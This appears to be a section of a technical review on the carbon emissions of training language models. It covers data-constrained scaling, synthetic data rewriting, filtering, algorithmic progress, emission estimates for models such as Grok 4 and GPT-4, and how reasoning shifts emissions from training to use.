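Suppose a developer wants to match the loss of a compute-optimal model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.37 trillion fresh tokens, but has less text. The table shows how to reach that loss with the least compute, according to the formulas of Muennighoff and colleagues. The emissions figures use 0.37 kg per 10¹⁸ FLOP, as in earlier examples.

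| Unique tokens | Parameters | Passes | Tokens processed | Emissions (tCO2e) | Carbon (fresh text = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.37 trillion | 70 billion | 1 | 1.37 trillion | 214 | 1 |
| 0.69 trillion | 66 billion | 2.3 | 1.55 trillion | 229 | 1.07 |
| 0.34 trillion | 67 billion | 5.8 | 1.97 trillion | 297 | 1.4 |
| 0.23 trillion | 74 billion | 11.5 | 2.6 trillion | 432 | 2.0 |
| 0.17 trillion | 91 billion | 23 | 3.9 trillion | 789 | 3.7 |
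| Under 0.14 trillion | – | – | – | Out of reach | – |

Training with half as much new text raises emissions only slightly, but training with an eighth as much nearly quadruples them. With less than about a tenth, no amount of compute can make up for the missing text.

The discount on extra parameters strongly affects these numbers and is probably wrong. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) found that Muennighoff and colleagues had taken their basic loss formula from DeepMind's experiments, and that it fit their own single-pass runs poorly. Refitting it raised the constant for parameters from 5.3 to 3,294, so extra parameters kept almost all their value. With that change alone, using a quarter of the text would raise carbon emissions by 7% instead of 38%, and even a tenth of the text would be enough, with emissions about 29%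 higher.

Overfitting, by contrast, is likely to make the rows with 11 or more passes too optimistic for ordinary training methods. Chai and Xiong predict that, with 0.5 billion unique tokens, loss is lowest for a 164-million-parameter model after 5.3 passes, and that more compute then raises it. At that point, the repeated text is only as useful to a model of that size as about 1.5 billion fresh tokens.

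### Saving data by spending compute

Regularisation methods such as weight decay limit overfitting and make further compute useful again. Lovelace and colleagues trained models on 250 million unique tokens and compared their perplexity, a measure of prediction error that rises with the loss. With ordinary weight decay, doubling the compute from 5 × 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP raised perplexity from 22.9 to 23.1. With weight decay ten times as strong, the same doubling lowered it from 21.7 to 20.3. Stronger weight decay takes no extra compute, but it raises the loss when a model sees each text only once.

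Kim and colleagues studied how much a model can gain from a fixed amount of data when compute is unlimited. They restricted training to 200 million tokens of web text and tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of passes for each model size. Their best single model had 1.4 billion parameters, made eight passes over the data and matched an ordinary recipe given 2.09 times as much data. Averaging the predictions of five such models matched the ordinary recipe given 3.75 times as much data. They extrapolated that this multiple would reach 5.17 with infinitely many, infinitely large models.

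Training the single model took 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1,100 times as much as one compute-optimal pass over the same text. The ensemble took about ten times as much compute as the single model, assuming each member made 16 passes, as the researchers' rule of thumb suggests. At this scale, emissions are only about 5 kg of CO2e for the single model and 50 kg for the ensemble. But if the ratios stay the same, compute grows with the square of the dataset size. Applying the single-model recipe to 1 trillion unique tokens would emit about 125,000 tons, compared with 110 tons for a compute-optimal pass.

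Using an ensemble also multiplies emissions, because every member must process every token. Kim and colleagues reduced this problem by training one 300-million-parameter model on text generated by an ensemble of eight. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

Another method, random masking, hides some of the text during training and takes less compute. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, estimate that it helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique data. It doesn't increase the compute needed to run the model.

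### Rewriting text with another model

A language model can also rewrite existing documents, for example as tutorials or lists of questions and answers. Training on the new versions avoids exact repetition, but generating them takes energy.

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, include the compute used for rewriting text in the total budget. They count four operations per rewriter parameter for each rewritten token, two for reading the source and two for writing. With a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter and a budget of 10²² FLOP, the best share of rewritten text was 32%. Generating that text took about 1.6% of the compute, because the model trained on it was much larger, at 22 billion parameters. The larger model's average loss was 0.983 bits per byte of text, compared with 1.061 for a model trained on natural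 text alone with the same budget.

About a third of that improvement came from one test source, a collection of computer code. The rewriter had been trained on much more code than the natural text contained, so its output included knowledge from outside that text. Training the rewriter took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, eleven times the whole budget, and Roberts and colleagues leave this out. The omission is reasonable if many developers share the rewriter, but not if one developer trains it for a single model.

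They therefore also tested rewriters that were the same size as the final model and trained on the same 5 billion tokens. Each rewritten token then takes two thirds more compute than a natural one. Even so, mixtures with rewritten text reached a lower loss than repetition alone at every model size up to 3 billion parameters. Models trained only on the natural text began to overfit after about three passes. At the largest budget, the best mixture for the 3-billion-parameter model was 71% rewritten text, and generating that text took about a third of the compute.

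Other projects report a wide range of costs:

| Source | Cost of generating text | Cost of training |
|---|---|---|
| *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), 1.1 billion parameters | 19% of the total | 81% of the total |
| *It's All Training* (2026), including development | 10,804 GPU-hours | 4,936 GPU-hours |
| *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), Portuguese models | 14,400 kWh (5.5 tCO2e) | 873 kWh (0.3 tCO2e) for a 0.67-billion-parameter model |
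| Morrison and colleagues, Olmo 3 | 675 tCO2e | 647 tCO2e for all final runs |

The size of the generator explains much of the difference. The Tucano developers generated their text with a 32-billion-parameter model, nearly 50 times as large as the model in the table. They also trained other models on the text, so the emissions per model are lower than the comparison suggests.

The text generated for Olmo 3 was meant for the stages after pre-training, so it did not replace scarce web text. The 675 tons is also a rough estimate, which assumes 200 W per processor and applies the Texas cluster's efficiency and carbon intensity to Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee.

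The extra training can use more compute than generating the text. In the first project in the table, the full method used 2.6 times as much compute as repeating the text. Training alone accounts for about 2.1 of that, because the model processed more tokens. For a 400-million-parameter model, the full method used five times as much compute as repetition.

Experiments to find a good method add to the total. For *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) generated over a trillion tokens to compare instructions, generators and source texts. Developers who reuse the resulting dataset, as Roberts and colleagues did, avoid repeating that work.

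### Filtering

Filtering removes poor text so that a model learns more from each token. It can lower emissions for a given result, but it also makes unique text scarcer. Datology AI, a company that sells data curation, says its rewritten dataset trains models up to 7.7 times faster than open web data. If the claim holds, training emissions would fall by a similar factor, not counting emissions from producing the data.

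The benefit of filtering depends on how much compute the developer has. *Curió-Edu 7B* (2025) tested educational filtering while adapting existing models to Portuguese. In one comparison, filtered text gave slightly better results than unfiltered text when both models were limited to 20 billion tokens, but slightly worse results when the developers could use the full 100-billion-token collection.

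Mohri and colleagues found a similar reversal when they compared 670 million tokens of raw web text with five filtered versions. The raw text gave the worst results at small compute budgets and the best at large ones, provided the model had at least 330 million parameters. They estimate that not filtering a 240-trillion-token web collection could become the best choice at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about 26,000 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, so filtering still makes sense for current models.

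The evidence on how strict a filter should be is mixed. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found no clear trend in the best filtering threshold as compute increased. That study evaluated models by benchmark accuracy, while Mohri and colleagues mainly used loss, which may explain part of the disagreement.

### Larger models or more passes

When the amount of text is fixed, developers can use extra compute to add parameters or to make more passes over the text. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended increasing the number of passes slightly faster than the number of parameters. In a test with 25 billion unique tokens, the model sized with their formula had 27% fewer parameters than the one sized with the Chinchilla formula and reached a lower loss with the same compute.

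Lovelace and colleagues found the opposite in smaller experiments. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for each model, a 2.2-billion-parameter model trained for three passes reached a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 20.4 for a 700-million-parameter model trained for ten passes (lower is better). Training emissions should be about the same for both, so the larger model is the better use of carbon in training. However, it would need about three times as much computation to process each token once deployed.

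Chai and Xiong recommend increasing model size and the number of passes over the data at about the same rate, until repeated tokens are worth about half as much as fresh ones. When text is scarce, a larger model is therefore the better choice once further passes add little, as long as regularisation keeps it from overfitting. If regularisation can't prevent overfitting, neither a larger model nor more passes will help, and a better model requires new or rewritten text.

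Repeating data does the least harm to small models trained on a lot of text. Chai and Xiong found that the loss added by repetition is roughly proportional to the number of extra passes times N/U, the parameters per unique token. Four passes over 3.8 trillion tokens would supply about as much text as Meta used for Llama 3.1. By Chai and Xiong's formula, this repetition would add less than 0.0001 bits per byte to the loss of the 8-billion-parameter model and about 0.006 to that of the 405-billion-parameter one. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the experiments, but they suggest that a shortage of text would raise the carbon emissions from training the largest models long before it prevented developers from overtraining small ones.

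## Algorithmic progress and the carbon cost of a fixed capability over time

The constants in a scaling law describe one training recipe: a particular architecture, text collection, tokenizer and optimiser. When developers improve the recipe, a model needs fewer parameters (N) or training tokens (D) to reach the same capability. For example, if better text lowered the data constant B in the refitted Chinchilla formula by 10%, the same model would reach the same loss with 25% fewer tokens, and its training would emit 25% less carbon.

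An estimate of the tons emitted for a given N × D needs updating only when the chips, data centre or grid change, but an estimate of the tons needed to reach a given capability also needs updating whenever the training recipe improves.

### A sixfold gain each year

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before models score close to the maximum, so old and new models rarely share a test. The researchers collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted a capability to each model and a difficulty to each benchmark. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between the two. They then related capability to training compute:

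**capability = k × ln(training compute) + b**

Here k measures how much capability improves with extra compute within one recipe, and b measures the quality of the recipe. Across three generations of Meta's Llama models, the estimated average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. At constant capability, the natural logarithm of compute can therefore fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or 1.77, each year, which is a roughly sixfold reduction in compute.

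A sixfold annual gain compounds to 36-fold over two years. Meta estimates that training Llama 3.1 405B emitted 8,930 tCO2e. The table shows what training an equally capable model later would emit on the same hardware and grid.

| Annual efficiency gain | Basis | After one year (tCO2e) | After two years (tCO2e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low end of the range | 8,930 | 8,930 |
| 4 | k from Llama 2 | 2,230 | 560 |
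| 6 | Average k | 1,490 | 250 |
| 20 | k from Llama 3.1 | 450 | 22 |
| 50 | High end of the range | 180 | 4 |

The range is so wide mainly because k is uncertain. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the low value from Llama 3.1 but found no strong reason to exclude it. Another problem with using Llama models is that Meta trained the members of each recent family on about the same amount of text, so k measures the benefit of adding parameters, which can differ from the benefit of adding compute and splitting it well between parameters and text.

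The central estimate fits the growth in compute. Capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year in total, which leaves about 0.25 for extra compute. With k at 0.168, a gain of that size would require 4.5 times as much compute each year, close to a published estimate of 4.1 times for notable models.

Individual cases can differ greatly from the average. DeepSeek-V3, released five months after Llama 3.1 405B, performed about as well with less than a tenth of the compute. A sixfold annual gain would have roughly halved the compute over that period. Meta could already have made part of the saving when it trained Llama, but it chose a dense design.

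### Gains that depend on scale

Ho and colleagues assume that a better training recipe saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, though they acknowledge this may be wrong. The earlier study *Algorithmic progress in language models* also tested whether the scaling law's exponents improved over time and found the effect negligible.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimated a much smaller gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small transformers, removed one modern component at a time, and measured how much more compute the models needed. Most components saved less than half the compute. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold saving, compared with the 21.7-fold saving predicted by multiplying the individual savings. Even with generous allowances for better data, tokenizers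 and mixtures of experts, the total was less than 100-fold, compared with the earlier study's estimate of 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023.

The researchers attribute most of the gap to scale. An LSTM, which processes text one token at a time, falls further behind a transformer as compute grows. When they extrapolate to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, switching from LSTMs to transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. Moving from the 2020 scaling advice to Chinchilla's reduces it by another factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted reduces it by a factor of 2.6. The first two changes account for 88% of the total reduction on a logarithmic scale.

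That extrapolation is long, because the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters. It also leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. The researchers count mixtures of experts as a constant twofold saving, although the studies described earlier found savings that grow with the budget and reach sevenfold.

If Gundlach and colleagues are broadly right, emissions forecasts for small models go out of date more slowly than those for large ones. Past rates of algorithmic progress would also be a poor guide to the future, because a developer who already uses transformers and the Chinchilla split between model size and data can't save carbon by adopting them again. Gundlach and colleagues show that modern mixture-of-experts models appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with dense transformers.

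*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for the dependence on scale. Developers may have found methods that favour large budgets because their budgets were growing. If so, a limit on compute or carbon might lead them to look for methods that save more at a fixed scale.

Better data may matter more than these experiments suggest. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public model recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model. At the largest budget, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If these gains multiply, the total reduction is 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The models were tested on fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, and newer collections may contain more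 text resembling the questions.

A 1.9-fold annual gain is close to the 2.1-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate for 2012 to 2023. At 2.1-fold, matching Llama 3.1 405B after two years would emit about 2,000 tCO2e, instead of 250 at the sixfold rate. The slower estimates cover only pre-training, while the sixfold estimate is based on the scores of finished models, so it also includes improvements from later training.

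### What 10²⁶ operations emit

Companies that train the most capable models rarely publish N or D. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, released some of the company's data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports.

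A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 70 million GPU-hours on H100 GPUs with a peak of 989 TFLOP/s and 40% utilisation. Epoch AI assumes that each H100 draws three quarters of its rated 700 W on average, that the other equipment multiplies this by 2.03, and that the PUE is 1.2. These assumptions give 1,279 W per GPU, or 90 GWh for the whole run.

| Electricity | Carbon intensity (kg/kWh) | Emissions from 10²⁶ operations (tCO2e) |
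|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 0.49 | 44,000 |
| US average | 0.385 | 35,000 |
| France, as for BLOOM | 0.057 | 5,100 |

The run would take about 120 GWh at Olmo 3's energy per operation, which is higher because Olmo 3's GPUs ran more slowly. Newer chips or 8-bit arithmetic would lower the figure. Making the hardware would add about 900 tons at the rate Morrison and colleagues use for the OLMo models, or about 4,000 tons at the rate implied by the GPT-4 estimate in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*.

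These are upper limits for most Claude models, since many used considerably less than 10²⁶ operations. The largest may have used more.

Such outside guesses can be wrong. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, had estimated the training compute of Anthropic's Opus 4 models at 3 × 10²⁶ operations, partly by working backwards from assumptions about the cost of running them. That corresponded to about 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter. After the disclosure, he lowered his guess to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7 × 10²⁵ operations by 6ND, about a quarter of his earlier estimate.

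His estimate of the chips required fell only by half, because he had assumed 8-bit arithmetic and now thinks Anthropic used 16-bit, which takes about twice as much chip time per operation. An error in the estimated number of operations therefore need not cause an equal error in the carbon estimate.

### Two estimates for Grok 4

Estimates of the emissions from training the same model can differ by more than a factor of two. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 used 246 million H100-hours and 310 GWh and emitted 154,000 tCO2e, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 72,816 tCO2e.

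The two estimates probably start from the same GPU-hours, since the survey draws on Epoch AI's data. Multiplying 246 million GPU-hours by 700 W, a PUE of 1.1 and the US average of 0.385 kg/kWh gives 72,900 tons, almost exactly the Stanford figure. Epoch AI used a carbon intensity of 0.49 kg/kWh because the data centre ran on gas turbines. The whole difference between the estimates comes from this carbon intensity, which is 1.27 times the US average, and Epoch AI's assumptions about power, which make the energy 1.66 times as high.

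Epoch AI's estimate is better suited to this data centre because it accounts for the rest of the servers and the actual source of electricity. But the GPU-hours are based on vague public statements from xAI, and an error in them would affect both figures equally.

For GPT-4, the disagreement is larger. Stanford HAI estimates 5,184 tCO2e, while *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* estimates about 15,000, based on 57 million A100-hours and 32.8 GWh of electricity. Manufacturing makes up 3,300 tons of the higher estimate. The rest of the gap must come from different assumptions about energy use or the grid. Stanford HAI's estimate of 597 tCO2e for DeepSeek-V3 also looks low. At a PUE of 1.1 and a grid carbon intensity of 0.581 kg/kWh, it implies that each GPU drew only about 335 W.

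### Reinforcement learning and reasoning

Pre-training compute has also become a weaker guide to capability because developers now do more training after it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to problems, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Kaplan points out that the pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

The table shows how large the effect can be. It uses data from Anthropic and OpenAI on four OpenAI models, as collected in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The capability scores come from an index that Anthropic built from many tests.

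| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The o1 and o3 models were trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. They score far above GPT-4o at nearly the same loss, and also above GPT-4.5, which has the lowest loss of the four. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140. The test settings differed between models, so small gaps in the index mean little.

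Pre-training loss can also fall faster without capability improving faster. Radar Digital cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluation group, that OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Measures of capability show no similar acceleration.

Reinforcement learning also adds compute and carbon that 6ND leaves out when D counts only pre-training tokens. Generating a token takes about 2N operations, and learning from it takes another 6N. If the model learns from only one in four of the answers it generates, each token it learns from takes about 14N operations. Generation also uses more energy per operation than ordinary training.

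Reasoning moves some of the emissions from training to use. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that it improves a model as much as ten times the pre-training compute would. At 20 training tokens per parameter, ten times the compute means a model 3.2 times as large. A 70-billion-parameter reasoning model might therefore match an ordinary one with 221 billion parameters, but write 2,000 tokens per answer instead of 200. Each answer would take about three times as many operations as the larger model's. Not counting prompts and reinforcement learning, these extra operations would cancel the saving in pre-training after about 28 billion answers.

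The same model, with N and D unchanged, can also use very different amounts of energy depending on how long it reasons. Stanford HAI reports estimates of 8.4 Wh for a medium-length prompt to GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting, 13.1 Wh at medium and 21.9 Wh at high.

### The 2022 forecast of a plateau

Patterson and colleagues forecast that training emissions would level off and then shrink by 2030 if the whole field adopted four practices: efficient models, specialised chips, efficient data centres and clean locations. Their main example was a 747-fold cut between 2017 and 2021 in the emissions from training a translation-era transformer to the same quality.

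| Change | Reduction in emissions |
|---|---|
| More efficient model (Primer instead of the original Transformer) | 4.2 |
| Google's TPU v4 instead of a P100 GPU | 13.7 |
| More efficient data centre | 1.4 |
| Cleaner grid | 9 |

Only the factor of 4.2 is algorithmic progress, and two of the other gains can't continue for long. Google's PUE is already about 1.1, so perfect efficiency would save only another 9% of energy. The cleanest grids emit 15 to 20 grams per kilowatt-hour, about a third of the level in the example. Chips keep improving, but Stanford HAI puts the gain at about tenfold in a decade, or 26% a year.

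The second example from Patterson and colleagues compares GPT-3 with GLaM, a better-performing mixture-of-experts model that Google developed 18 months later. Training GLaM took 2.8 times less energy. It also emitted about 14 times less carbon, mostly because the electricity grid was cleaner. Patterson and colleagues estimate that training GLaM only until it matched GPT-3 would have halved its emissions, to around 20 tCO2e. Emissions for a fixed capability have therefore fallen steeply, as they expected.

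They also found that machine learning used a steady 10% to 15% of Google's energy in sample weeks from 2019 to 2021. But Google's total energy use was growing, so the energy used by machine learning grew too.

Early evidence on total emissions was mixed. *Counting Carbon* (2023) examined 95 models from nine years and found that emissions did not rise consistently over time within each task. Emissions from machine-translation models had fallen since 2019.

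Later evidence clearly indicates that emissions from the largest training runs have risen. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* estimated the energy used to train 234 notable models and found exponential growth from 2013 to 2025. Emissions still grew in a simulation that cut the carbon intensity of electricity by 25% every year from 2019. Wang and colleagues' estimates for popular open models also rose steeply.

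The study interprets this as a rebound effect, in which efficiency gains encourage developers to train larger models. Its data are consistent with that but can't show what developers would have done without the gains. Its measure of software efficiency is also misleading because it divides training compute by the number of parameters. For a dense model, that ratio is just 6D, where D is the number of training tokens, so a model trained on more text looks less efficient even if its training recipe is better.

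Developers did not adopt all four practices. xAI, for example, used gas turbines. But location alone doesn't explain the growth in emissions. The 310 GWh that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4 would still have produced about 27,000 tCO2e on the Oklahoma grid that Google used for GLaM, nearly 50 times the usual estimate for GPT-3.

The forecast runs to 2030, so it could still come true. Anthropic's figures suggest that new records no longer always require a larger training run. At 40% utilisation, Grok 4's estimated GPU-hours correspond to 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations, over three times the limit for most Claude models of 2026. But total emissions also depend on how many models companies train and how much they experiment.
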